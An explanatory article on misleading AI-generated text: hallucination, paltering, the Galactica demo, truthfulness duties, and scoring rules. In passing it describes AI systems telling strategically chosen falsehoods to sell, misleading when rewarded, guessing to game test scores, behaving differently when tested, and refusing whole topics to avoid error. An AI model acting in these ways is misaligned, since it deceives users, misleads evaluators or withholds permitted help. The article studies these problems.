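# Context-sensitive and blanket restrictions on misleading AI-generated text

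## Misleading generated text and the ways to restrict it

Misleading text is text likely to leave its reader with a false belief, even if every sentence in it is true. People have long written such text, but language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now produce it in seconds and in whatever style a user asks for. Journals, courts, companies and legislatures have written rules in response. Some are blanket restrictions, which forbid a kind of text, or a tool that makes it, whatever the use or audience. Others are context-sensitive, so whether they apply depends on the text's purpose, audience, stakes or presentation. Which kind works better depends largely on how much of the harm comes from the words themselves and how much from the situation in which someone reads or uses them.

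### Why fluent text can be false

A language model begins as a statistical model of writing. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text until it gives high probability to the sort of thing people write. To produce a reply, it picks a likely next word, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. Ng (2022) pointed out in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* that a model that makes up facts can still do well on the training objective.

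*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model's error rate when writing statements is at least about twice its error rate on the easier task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Two correction terms weaken this bound, but both are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, sorting is close to guesswork unless the training text repeats the fact. So if 20 percent of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a freshly trained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the text is true. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

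A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no such errors, and later training could encourage that answer where it fits. Kalai and colleagues say these errors persist because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a developer who tunes a model for high scores is rewarding guesses. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters add to the problem because they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no model can avoid hallucinating on every input if any mismatch with the right answer counts as a hallucination. Under that definition, "I don't know" presumably counts as one too, so the result is less damning than it sounds.

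### Four things that go by one name

Hallucination here means a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact when no one asked it to invent anything. Fabrication on request, such as a made-up news report that a user wants for a short story, is different, even though the text might be identical.

Accurate text can also mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses the word "paltering" for technically true statements that leave out key context. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists omission separately and uses the term "pragmatic distortion" for true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implication. Deliberate disinformation depends on a person's intent to deceive. That person may have asked for the falsehood or passed on a convenient hallucination.

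A rule against false statements does not cover paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, and a rule against paltering is hard to apply. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined conversations in which humans or language models tried to talk someone into an answer. Human and machine judges agreed less about which statements were true but misleading than about any other category. The same data give some support to restricting only false statements. True but misleading statements appeared in 37 percent of the language models' conversations and false ones in 51 percent, but only 51 of all 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without false ones. This overlap might not last under a ban on falsehood, since a persuader who may not lie has more reason to palter.

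### One invented drug trial in four settings

Suppose a model produces a paragraph about loravexine, a drug that does not exist. The paragraph describes a fictitious twelve-week trial with 412 patients, in which the drug cut migraine days by 38 percent and caused no serious side effects. It ends with a reference to a nonexistent journal article.

If the paragraph appears in a novel, where a crooked executive reads it aloud to investors, the falsehood is harmless and necessary to the plot. Readers know that novelists make things up, and nobody can fill a prescription for loravexine.

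An instructor might give trainee fact-checkers a misleading AI-generated paragraph and ask them what is wrong with it. Full Fact, the fact-checking organisation behind *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, runs courses of this general kind. The exercise works only if the paragraph is both false and convincing, so a model that refused to write it, or deliberately wrote it badly, would be less useful. False examples may also be useful for training models. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) argues that invented citations and hidden assumptions recur across topics, so developers have to teach models to recognise these patterns, which remain even after particular false claims are deleted from the training text. However, a trainee can post the practice paragraph online without its worksheet, putting it in a context the instructor did not choose.

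A patient with migraine asks a chatbot about new treatments and gets the same paragraph. The patient wants accurate information, may well not look up the reference, and might put off a treatment that works while trying to get one that doesn't exist.

When the paragraph is part of a journal submission, editors and reviewers read it first, and their job includes checking it. If they let it through, other authors cite it, and a review of migraine drugs may count its 412 patients as evidence. This could leave people who never see the paragraph worse off.

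Most of the difference comes from five features of the setting. The first is the expectation of truth. The chatbot's reply and the submission are sincere assertions, meaning they are offered to the reader as true, while the executive's speech is a line in a story. What readers may expect also varies between domains such as law, advertising and casual talk. The second feature is reliance, which means believing or acting on a text without checking it. The third is the stakes, or what the reader or somebody else loses if the text is wrong. The fourth is ease of checking, which depends on the claim as well as the reader. Anyone can search for the missing article in a minute, but a subtly wrong figure attached to a real trial might need a specialist. The fifth is scale, which multiplies harm without creating any. One bad answer to a trusting patient does more damage than a million copies of the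 novel, and it becomes a public health problem if a chatbot gives it to everyone with migraine.

### Where a rule can attach

A restriction must apply at some stage between when a model is built and when it might cause injury. The table gives a hypothetical rule for the loravexine paragraph at each stage.

| Point | A possible rule | What the enforcer knows about the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers remove invented trials from the training text | Nothing about any particular reader |
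| Model output | The model refuses to describe trials that never took place | The request, and whatever purpose the user states |
| Product | A company closes its medical chatbot, or opens it to doctors only | The intended customers |
| Use | A hospital forbids staff to send patients unchecked generated text | The job the text does there |
| Publication | A journal rejects submissions that cite non-existent articles | The audience, though often not how the author wrote the text |
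| Proven effect | A court awards damages to a patient whom the text harmed | Most of it, after the harm |

The further down the table a rule sits, the more is known about the setting and the smaller the chance of preventing harm. A rule at the training stage almost has to be a blanket one. A rule about proven effects can take every circumstance into account, but only after the patient has been hurt. In the middle rows, a rule-maker can choose between blanket and context-sensitive restrictions, but users can lie about the setting. For example, someone who wants a fake trial for a scam can say it is for a novel.

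### From blanket to context-sensitive

Context-sensitive and blanket restrictions are two ends of a scale. A clear example of a blanket restriction would be an instruction that a model never describe a clinical trial that did not take place. This would protect patients from being misled, but it would also prevent the model from writing such a description for a novelist or an instructor. The advantages are that everyone knows what the rule is, a tester can find out in an afternoon whether the model follows it, and users cannot get around it with a cover story.

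The honesty standard that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models is closer to the context-sensitive end. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character* quotes it as saying that Claude "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true". The word "sincerely" limits the rule. Zvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* explains that playing a character or arguing as devil's advocate counts as what Anthropic calls a performative assertion. Under this standard, the same words are acceptable in the executive's speech but not in the answer to the patient. The drawback is that a person or a model has to judge correctly which situation it is.

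Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* as a whole mixes blanket and context-sensitive restrictions. It keeps a few "hard constraints" for especially high-stakes behaviour and leaves most other things to judgement. The company grants that fixed rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but worries that they go wrong in situations their drafters did not foresee.

### Galactica, November 2022

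An early public fight over misleading generated text concerned a language model for science. Meta, Facebook's parent company, opened a demo of it on 15 November 2022, and it lasted three days. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Galactica* that scientists had more papers than they could read (a single preprint server took in 516 a day that May), and that search engines only pointed to documents. They proposed that a model might combine the documents' contents and write literature reviews and encyclopedia articles itself.

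The team trained Galactica on a curated collection that included 48 million papers, textbooks and sets of lecture notes, partly to test whether cleaner data would make a better model. It did, up to a point. The largest version scored 20.4 percent on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, while Google's much bigger PaLM scored 8.8 percent. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers are true, it scored 26 percent, which was higher than the two other models in the comparison but low enough for the team to conclude that bad data was only part of the problem. That fits the theorem Kalai and colleagues published three years later. The Galactica team also called a layer for verifying output "critical" in production use.

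The publicity was less careful. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, announced that a user could type in some text and get "a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything", according to a magazine article quoted in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2022). *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (Ars Technica, 2022) reports that one visitor got an encyclopedia entry on a fictional paper about the benefits of eating crushed glass. In *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean*, Greene (2022) got the explanation that glass supplies "dietary silicon".

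The less dramatic failures were more worrying. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked Galactica about things he knew and found every answer wrong or biased, in text that "sounded right and authoritative". Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible* reported that the model attributed non-existent papers to real authors. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* described tests in its writers' own fields, where the model used the right buzzwords but mixed up the details of related algorithms. It added that a summary only an expert can check is useless as an explanation. The demo's safety filter returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS". This blanket restriction on topics blocked HIV research but not the text about crushed glass.

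Meta closed the demo on 17 November and left the model available to researchers. Joelle Pineau, then its vice president of AI research, later told VentureBeat, for *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), that the company wanted "to make sure that people were not misled into using it", and that the public had mistaken a research project for a product. In a post-mortem that Willison (2023) reproduced, Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, said that an overstretched team of eight had released a raw model without checks and relied on four disclaimers about hallucination, and that "obviously this didn't work". Omar Sanseviero, posting as osanseviero (2022), pointed out that the interface made the output look like real papers. This may be part of the reason the disclaimers failed, because the design encouraged readers to expect the text to be true.

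Black feared that generated text would pollute real submissions and that other papers would then copy its false citations. *Danger to science* (The Decoder, 2022) reported that the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus predicted a "tipping point" in the flow of misinformation. LeCun compared Galactica to a driving assistant, which helps a driver who remains responsible. He told Greene that it is the job of academics and journalists not to be fooled. In his parting remark on the demo, he said it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

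LeCun had a fair point about the crushed glass, since a journalist who asks for an absurd paper to show that the model will write one has not been misled. But his defence doesn't apply to Black's tests, in which an expert used the tool much as Meta had advertised it. Ng supported the research but favoured limited-access trials before any public demo. The Decoder objected that stopping Galactica would solve little because scientists would turn to general models that might be even less accurate. Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also hallucinated but drew large numbers of users. Meta limited its next model, Llama, to researchers who filled in a form, but someone leaked it within about a week.

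In 2024 LeCun said that scientific publishing "was not hurt" after all, according to *Who killed Galactica* (Naik, 2024). Black's prediction has partly come true. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) puts the 2023 figure at one in 2,828. The newest models, however, almost never invent references, according to a Stanford study that Губайловский describes in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Rojas's *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (2026) reports a top score of 92.4 percent on a test of answering easy questions correctly every time.

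## Arguments over whether generated text must be accurate

Galactica's makers and its critics agreed that a tool for scientists should be accurate, but there is less agreement about generated text in general. Some philosophers and lawyers want a truthfulness duty, a general obligation on AI systems or their makers to avoid stating falsehoods. Others think accuracy is the right standard for some kinds of text and irrelevant or insufficient for the rest. These positions overlap, since the first group makes room for novels and the second still wants medical advice to be true. They disagree mostly about whether a text has to be true unless someone has marked it as an exception.

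### A duty to avoid negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), published a year before ChatGPT, makes the most detailed case for such a duty. It focuses less on the random mistakes of the models of the day than on future systems that would choose their statements for their effect on people. A sales program that learns which sentences lead to purchases will use false ones if they sell better, and it could tell a different falsehood to each of a million customers. This is true whether or not it makes sense to say that the program intends to deceive.

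Laws against human lying often require an intention to deceive or proof of harm. Evans and colleagues doubt that either test would suit machines. A program may have no intentions that a court could recognise, harm is hard to trace, and people who believe a falsehood often never find out. They also decline to make honesty the main standard. They define a system as honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if it states only what is true. Nobody can reliably tell what a model believes, and a rule about beliefs would reward a system for coming to believe convenient falsehoods.

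Requiring an AI system to say only true things is too strict, because neither the system nor its judges always know what is true. The proposed standard is therefore to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. The acceptable likelihood depends partly on how confidently the system states the claim. A claim that is more likely true than false can still violate the standard if the system presents it as certain.

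To illustrate negligence, Evans and colleagues imagine an AI hat seller that says its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one band of it. The claim is negligent if nearly all other sales systems, asked the same question about the same hats, would give a more accurate answer or say "I don't know". The seller's own abilities don't count, because otherwise a company could escape the rule by using a weak model. The standard rises as the other systems improve.

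Judges could also give each statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1. To rate a whole system, Evans and colleagues suggest a penalty for each statement of (1 − accuracy)<sup>a</sup>, where a larger *a* makes outright falsehoods count for more relative to half-truths. Suppose one chatbot makes ten half-true statements that score 0.5 each, while another makes nine perfect statements and one that scores 0. With *a* = 1, the total penalties are 5 and 1, so the second chatbot rates better. With *a* = 4, they are 0.625 and 1, so the first does. The formula doesn't determine the right value of *a*, so whoever chooses it must judge how many half-truths are as bad as one outright falsehood.

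Evans and colleagues give several reasons to hold machines to a stricter rule than people. They say that social pressure works poorly on a program, which cannot lose friends, and that an automated liar avoids the risk of whistleblowers that a human liar faces when using accomplices. They also expect strictness to have fewer drawbacks for machines. A company can record everything its system says, which would be intolerable surveillance if done to a person, and a machine's right to lie seems less worth protecting than a human's.

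### Who decides what is true

The proposal needs institutions to certify systems before release and to adjudicate statements that users challenge afterwards. If a system states a negligent falsehood once in a thousand inputs, certifiers would need thousands of test conversations to measure the rate. The system might also behave differently with testers than with the public. Adjudicators would see real conversations, but only after someone may have relied on what the system said.

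One worry, which Evans and colleagues share, is that requiring generated text to be accurate creates an office for deciding what is true. They warn that political interests could capture the office and use it for propaganda or censorship, and that honest mistakes could become doctrine. They also expect the rule to be harder for some users to follow than for others. A carmaker quoting fuel consumption could easily comply, but a public health agency that wanted its chatbot to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 was airborne would have found it much harder, although the claim has held up.

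Their main safeguard is to limit how confidently a system can make claims when judges cannot settle the facts. Economists disagree about whether minimum wages reduce employment, so a system could take either side if it admitted the disagreement. It could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist thinks otherwise. Adjudicators would publish their reasons, treat many rulings as provisional and avoid relying heavily on precedent.

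This makes the office less dangerous but leaves it with considerable power. The judges would no longer rule on minimum wages, but they would rule on whether the question is open, which is often what political fights are about. Wrongly declaring a question settled would silence a correct minority, while wrongly leaving one open would let a company use its chatbot to cast doubt on the dangers of its product. The judges also have to know at least as much as the systems they judge. In 2021 a group of human experts could outdo AI on almost any question, but Evans and colleagues expected that to end. After that, judges without trustworthy AI help must either penalise claims they cannot check or accept them.

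### Fiction, white lies and caveats

Taken literally, a duty to avoid falsehoods would forbid novels. Evans and colleagues avoid this result by asking whether a falsehood still serves its purpose once the audience knows it is false. Fiction does, and so do many simplified explanations for children. A system can therefore announce that it is about to tell a story, and the sentences that follow are not false in that context. The crooked executive's speech about loravexine, the invented migraine drug, would be allowed. But starting a story today does not normally justify a falsehood next week, when the listener thinks the story has ended.

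Some useful falsehoods work only on people who don't recognise them, such as a kind word about a bad haircut, a counsellor's lie to stop a patient from self-harm, or an undercover officer's cover story. Under the proposal, AI systems would refuse to produce these, with a few supervised exceptions, for instance for police with a court order. Consistent refusal protects secrets, since a personal assistant that never discusses its owner's private life reveals nothing by declining to. Refusal works less well for haircuts, because if a chatbot praises good ones and declines to comment on bad ones, users can infer that theirs is bad.

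So even this duty is not strictly a blanket restriction. It exempts text presented as fiction, allows researchers to build models that lie in order to study them, and can set stricter requirements for legal information than for television recommendations.

Relying on caveats creates a problem when text is copied elsewhere. Evans and colleagues want judges to read each claim in light of what came before it, but someone who finds the loravexine paragraph on a forum can't see the earlier text. Anyone who removes the caveat to deceive others is to blame, and ordinary rules against fraud may apply. But often the caveat is lost without anyone meaning harm, as when a student pastes the paragraph into shared notes or a web crawler collects it for the next model's training text.

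A writer could build the warning into the paragraph, perhaps by citing a *Journal of Invented Results*. The warning would then survive copying, but it would ruin the exercise for trainee fact-checkers. A caveat can also stay attached and still be of little use, as Galactica's four disclaimers showed. Evans and colleagues themselves fear that systems might surround every statement with caveats that users ignore, as they ignore terms of service. They hope that irritated customers will prefer systems with fewer caveats.

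### Careless speech and errors that add up

Another argument for a duty concerns errors too small for anyone to sue over. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell are less concerned about obvious hallucinations than about what they call careless speech. This is text that responds to a factual prompt, that an average user would reasonably take as true, and that has at least one of a list of flaws. The flaws include plain errors, one-sided sources, missing context, no sign of uncertainty, and references that don't support the claim, so an answer can be careless even if every sentence in it is true.

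The definition excludes fiction but covers more than encyclopedia questions. Asking for the best way to cook a steak counts as a factual prompt because a good answer depends on real cooking techniques. In August 2023 ChatGPT wrote a biography of one of the article's lead authors in the style of a pirate. The style was playful, but the biography still made a factual error by giving the wrong place of birth. A few months later, someone asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot a question that wrongly assumed Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, had been indicted. The chatbot supplied a scandal to explain the indictment and linked to a newspaper story about Johnson's and Donald Trump's separate troubles, which the chatbot had merged.

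Each such error misinforms one person, but Wachter and colleagues think the larger harm builds up over time. Models are more likely to repeat what their training text says most often, so majority accounts spread and minority ones become less visible. Generated filler then spreads across the web and into the training data of later models. Refusing to answer doesn't solve the problem, because a model that avoids a sensitive subject such as genocide can help to erase it from the history people learn.

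Shared errors are a serious problem for anyone who wants to judge each setting separately. If a chatbot gives ten million pupils the same wrong date for a treaty, no pupil loses much, and a regulator who looked only at the stakes of one homework question would not intervene. But the pupils cannot correct one another, as they often can when the mistakes come from teachers, who tend to misremember different dates. The error could also spread to later models, because some of the pupils will write web pages that those models learn from.

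The evidence for this kind of harm is limited. Wachter and colleagues say that a full account of it is not yet possible. They cite experiments in which models deteriorated after training on generated data, but most of these involved images, and they infer that text will behave the same way. A context-sensitive rule could also address cumulative harm without a universal duty by taking scale into account. It could require a chatbot with a hundred million users to pass tests that a school project would not have to pass.

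In 2024, the three authors found little help in European law. Duties to tell the truth applied mainly to particular professions, sectors and public bodies. Liability rules required claimants to prove fault, causation and damage, which is hard when the damage is a gradual decline in shared knowledge. The closest precedent they found was a German case about Google's autocomplete, which suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" to people who typed the name of a food-supplement company's chairman. He lost twice in lower courts, but in 2013 the Federal Court of Justice held that the suggestions infringed his personality rights. The court reasoned that users expect suggestions to have some real connection with the name, even though the program only reflects what others have searched for. Google did not have to check suggestions in advance, but once it knew of an infringement it had to prevent similar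 ones.

Most careless speech harms no one's reputation, so Wachter and colleagues would go further than the court did. Their proposed duty would require providers to align models with "ground truth", draw on a representative range of sources, and report publicly on how they do it, with local people involved on contentious topics. No public or private body would alone decide what is true.

The last condition is hard to reconcile with the first. The paper tries to do so by defining truth through procedure, that is, by how people investigate, debate and justify claims. A provider could then comply by showing that it had consulted widely and cited properly, which is easier to audit than truth but doesn't guarantee the migraine patient a correct answer. The paper also acknowledges that reasonable people can disagree about whether a given text is careless. Evans and colleagues had limited their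 proposal to plain falsehoods for this reason. They too wanted systems that avoid misleading people with true statements, but thought the idea too vague to enforce fairly.

### Different tests for different kinds of talk

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022) argue in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* against judging everything a chatbot says by a single standard. They draw on a familiar point from the philosophy of language, that "It's raining" is true or false, while "Take an umbrella" is neither, though it may be good or bad advice. They adopt a standard division of utterances into five kinds, each with its own test. The examples in the table are things a chatbot might say to someone with migraine.

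| Kind | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | "This drug is a tablet." | Does it match the world? |
| Directive | "See a neurologist this week." | Does it serve an end the listener has reason to pursue? |
| Expressive | "I'm sorry you're in pain." | Does the speaker have the feeling? |
| Performative | "I hereby approve your prescription." | Does saying so make it so? |
| Commissive | "I'll remind you tomorrow." | Does the speaker keep the promise? |

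Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think chatbots should be wary of expressing feelings, making declarations and making promises, because chatbots may lack the feelings, authority or memory that the words imply. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow exceptions, such as a therapy program that might say it is sorry if this helps the patient and the program is open about being a program.

The division weakens a duty of truthfulness less than it might seem to. Evans and colleagues are concerned with statements of fact, and other utterances usually imply some of these. "Ask your doctor for loravexine" is a directive, but it is faulty because it implies that loravexine exists, and there is no such drug.

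The stronger part of the argument is about purpose. The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as cooperation towards a shared goal, guided by maxims: say as much as the goal needs and no more, say what is true and supported, stay relevant, and be clear. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want chatbots to follow these maxims but point out that what satisfies them varies with context. In science the goal is reliable knowledge, so evidence, consistency and predictive accuracy matter most. Even within science, a school textbook may simplify in ways that a journal article may not, and two scientists may share untested hunches over coffee.

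How much evidence is enough also depends on the stakes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel borrow an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas about when to call a chemical toxic. If scientists require a very large amount of evidence, they will rarely call a safe chemical toxic, which suits producers, but they will clear more chemicals that are dangerous, which harms the people exposed. Two honest scientists with the same data could therefore disagree about what to assert. A fixed accuracy threshold for every subject would include a choice between these errors without making it explicit.

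Public debate has ideals besides accuracy, including civility, sincerity and a willingness to give reasons. People in a debate also talk about their needs and identities, and factual accuracy is a poor test of how well someone has described a need. In creative work the aim is originality, and factual accuracy hardly matters. Other limits can still apply to creative work. The text adventure game *AI Dungeon* sometimes produced sexual stories about children, and people then demanded filters for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

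Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that real conversations mix these domains, and give satire as an example. Suppose a spoof news item shows a real health minister promoting loravexine after a free holiday. Because the item is comedy, its details can be invented, but it is also political speech that suggests something about a real person, and its point depends on readers thinking the suggestion is roughly fair. The paper gives no formula for weighing one ideal against the other, and describes its three domains as simplifications.

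It also mentions, in a footnote, the worry that people could evade the rules by pretending to be creative. For example, someone might ask for a news report on a successful loravexine trial without giving a reason. Under the scheme in *Truthful AI*, the model can write the report if it first labels it as invented. Under a purpose-based standard, the model has to infer why the person wants the report. Neither approach stops someone who lies about writing a novel, and users can easily delete the label.

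A user's lie about their purpose matters more when the AI gives them more help. Anyone can write one fake news report by hand, but it is much harder to write a thousand versions, each tailored to a different patient forum, and few novelists would need them. A rule based on volume and targeting would be harder to evade than one based on the user's stated purpose.

### Accurate text that misleads

Suppose now that loravexine is a real drug and the trial took place. Migraine days fell by 38 percent among patients who took the drug and by 35 percent among those who took a placebo. A chatbot tells the patient, "In a twelve-week trial, people who took loravexine had 38 percent fewer migraine days." The statement is true, but the patient concludes from it that the drug prevents more than a third of migraines, when the reduction was only three percentage points greater than with the placebo.

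A rule against falsehoods would probably allow the chatbot's careful wording. Evans and colleagues would mark down a looser version, because they want judges to weight each reading of an ambiguous sentence by how likely listeners are to adopt it. If the chatbot had said that loravexine "cut migraine days by 38 percent", perhaps 80 percent of readers would think the drug caused the whole fall. If that reading gets an accuracy score of 0.1 and the other reading gets 1, the sentence scores 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28. The careful wording has only one literal reading and scores 1.

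They fall back on letting users question the system, which they call truthfulness amplification. The patient could ask, "Would an independent expert say you have misled me?" A truthful system that had misled the patient could not say no, and a refusal to answer would look suspicious. This is a clever use of a narrow rule, but it helps people who already suspect something, while the patient most at risk has no reason to ask.

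Wachter and colleagues would call the answer careless because it lacks vital context, and by Grice's maxims it says too little for the patient's purpose. The broader standards handle such omissions better, but they require someone to decide which omissions matter, when any answer leaves out almost everything that could be said.

The legal scholars Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* against treating accuracy as the goal, because outputs that are "not inaccurate" can still steer people through framing, emphasis or tone. Their main example is advertising inside a chatbot's answers. OpenAI had begun to experiment with product recommendations in ChatGPT, with prices, reviews and purchase links, and one user reported that a conversation about sushi produced a link to a nutrition programme. An OpenAI engineer attributed the link to hallucination. Whatever the cause, the product, price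 and link can all be correct in such a case, so the output would pass an accuracy test.

Li and colleagues also describe an "accuracy paradox". As a model becomes more accurate, its users trust new answers because earlier ones were right, and they stop checking, so the remaining errors do more damage. They think even one or two wrong answers in a thousand would cause serious trouble in law or medicine. They want regulators to stop treating accuracy as sufficient and to ask also for things like visible uncertainty, though they don't want developers to stop improving accuracy.

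If checking is unrelated to whether an answer is right, a tenfold drop in a model's error rate can produce the paradox only if users were checking more than nine answers in ten beforehand. Suppose a model is wrong 10 percent of the time and users leave 5 percent of its answers unchecked, so that 0.5 percent of all answers are both wrong and unchecked. If the error rate then falls to 1 percent, but users relax and leave 60 percent unchecked, the figure rises to 0.6 percent. If users had left half the answers unchecked from the start, the figure would fall from 5 percent to at most 1 percent, even if everyone stopped checking. A careful law firm might check more than nine answers in ten, but patients with migraine probably don't.

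The sum does not account for the possibility that people will trust a better model with more important decisions, which could make matters worse. Evans and colleagues had raised this possibility in 2021. They thought total harm would plausibly still fall, and recommended extra checks for high-stakes uses.

Some of the other evidence in *Beyond Accuracy* is only loosely related to accuracy. For instance, Li and colleagues argue that more accurate AI makes people's ideas more alike, and cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which 293 writers produced more similar stories when they had AI help. That experiment can't show that accuracy caused the similarity, because it compared writing with and without AI help rather than accurate models with inaccurate ones.

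### Whether a model asserts anything

All these standards assume that a chatbot's output can be an assertion. If a model only continues text, perhaps it no more lies than a parrot does. Jones and Bergen (2024) set out the dispute in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. Lying is usually defined as saying something one does not believe, intending someone else to believe it. Some philosophers think language models have the right sort of causal connection with the world to have beliefs or intentions. Others reply that models learn only patterns in the form of language and lack the contact with meaning that belief requires.

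Jones and Bergen work around the problem by defining deception as influence that induces false beliefs, regardless of what happens inside the system. They reserve "strategic deception" for systems that can produce true output but produce deceptive output when instructions or rewards encourage it. They admit that the broad definition departs from ordinary usage, and that "misleading output" might be a better name for the accidental cases. The distinction is worth keeping because a model that errs at random needs different treatment from one that misleads when it has an incentive to.

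Whether a model can assert anything may matter less than it seems for a duty on companies. The German court treated Google's autocomplete suggestions about the chairman as Google's own content because Google's program had produced them. Autocomplete had no opinion about him, and the claim did not depend on anyone at Google thinking he was a fraud. By the same reasoning, a company that offers a chatbot as a source of answers could be responsible for those answers even if the model asserts nothing. The philosophical question matters more where liability depends on a speaker's state of mind, as with "reckless disregard" for the truth in American defamation law.

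### Why a 2023 roundtable leaned towards sector rules

On 20 July 2023, New York University's Information Law Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington non-profit, hosted 27 scholars and digital-rights advocates to discuss how to regulate language models. According to *Regulating Large Language Models* (Friedl and Nicholas, 2024), participants were generally more interested in measures for specific sectors and risks than in broad "truthfulness obligations".

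One reason was that a rule dictating which standards or sources define misinformation would face a serious challenge under the First Amendment's free speech protections in the United States and similar protections elsewhere. Another was that businesses pay for reliable software, so developers already have a motive to make models more truthful. One participant recalled that Wikipedia and Google had set off similar panics about misinformation that came to nothing, and expected people to learn the limits of chatbots too.

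Others at the meeting doubted that general knowledge of those limits would be enough. People don't always know they are dealing with a model. Models at the time rarely gave sources, though this is less true now that many chatbots search the web. A model's weaknesses also vary with the job, so someone who knows that chatbots make things up may not know how one goes wrong when it screens job applicants or gives medical advice. This last point supports sector rules more directly than the others, because it means that a single warning or test would miss most of what users need to know.

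The meeting was a discussion without a vote, and the group reached no consensus on an overall system of regulation. The published account does not name the speakers. The commercial argument is also weaker for free consumer chatbots than for business software, because a company that earns money from recommendations has a reason to prefer answers that lead to sales.

Friedl and Nicholas report a suggestion from the day that would avoid some of the trouble over who decides what is true: the law could require a "reasonable complaint-handling system". A company would have to show that it could deal with the most serious and most common complaints. It would not have to show that it had acted on every complaint, which would be unworkable for questions without an objective answer. The German court had similarly required Google to act once it knew of a problem. However, such a system depends on users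 noticing errors, and careless speech is by definition the kind they tend to miss.

Sector rules are also hard to apply to chatbots that don't clearly belong to one sector. Wachter and colleagues point out that a medical chatbot falls between a health website and a doctor, which existing law treats separately, and that a general chatbot is even harder to place. A patient who asks a general chatbot about migraine is seeking medical advice, but the company that runs it may say that it sells a writing assistant. Regulators could instead apply medical standards whenever any chatbot answers a medical question. That rule would work only as well as the model could distinguish patients from people who ask medical questions for other reasons, such as novelists researching a book.

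## Formal models of accuracy targets and of bans

A rule that treats patients and novelists differently needs an AI model that can tell them apart. How accurately it must do so can partly be calculated, as can how confident it should be in an answer before giving it. Formal models of these choices leave out a great deal, but they show which facts, if collected, would settle an argument about accuracy or bans.

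### A perfectly truthful model that never answers

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the test on which Galactica scored 26 percent, has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. It counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I don't know" passes, as does a true but irrelevant remark. Lin, Hilton and Evans point out that a model that answers "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful by this standard.

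One of the models they tested came close to this by accident. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, answered, "You smash a mirror." The largest version answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues therefore also scored answers for informativeness, or whether an answer reduces the uncertainty that the question raises. The best model gave true answers 58 percent of the time, but only 21 percent of its answers were both true and informative. The human participant's figures were 94 and 87 percent. Lin and colleagues loosely compare truthfulness to precision and informativeness to recall. A search that returns one relevant page and misses a thousand others has perfect precision but very low recall.

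Someone still has to decide how much of one score to give up for the other. A rule that penalizes falsehoods but not silence sets this tradeoff by default, and the easiest way to comply is to say as little as possible. For example, a chatbot that declines every question about drugs will never recommend loravexine to the migraine patient, but it also won't tell the patient about treatments that work.

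### Paying for silence

Ordinary tests of language models reward guessing. A model with a 1-in-365 chance of guessing someone's birthday gains 1/365 of a point on average by guessing, and nothing by admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine used this grading and gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit.

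This affects how models rank. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The first, o4-mini, answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

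The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to write the scoring into the question, as some school examinations do. The instructions state a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). If an answer has probability *q* of being right, its expected score is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

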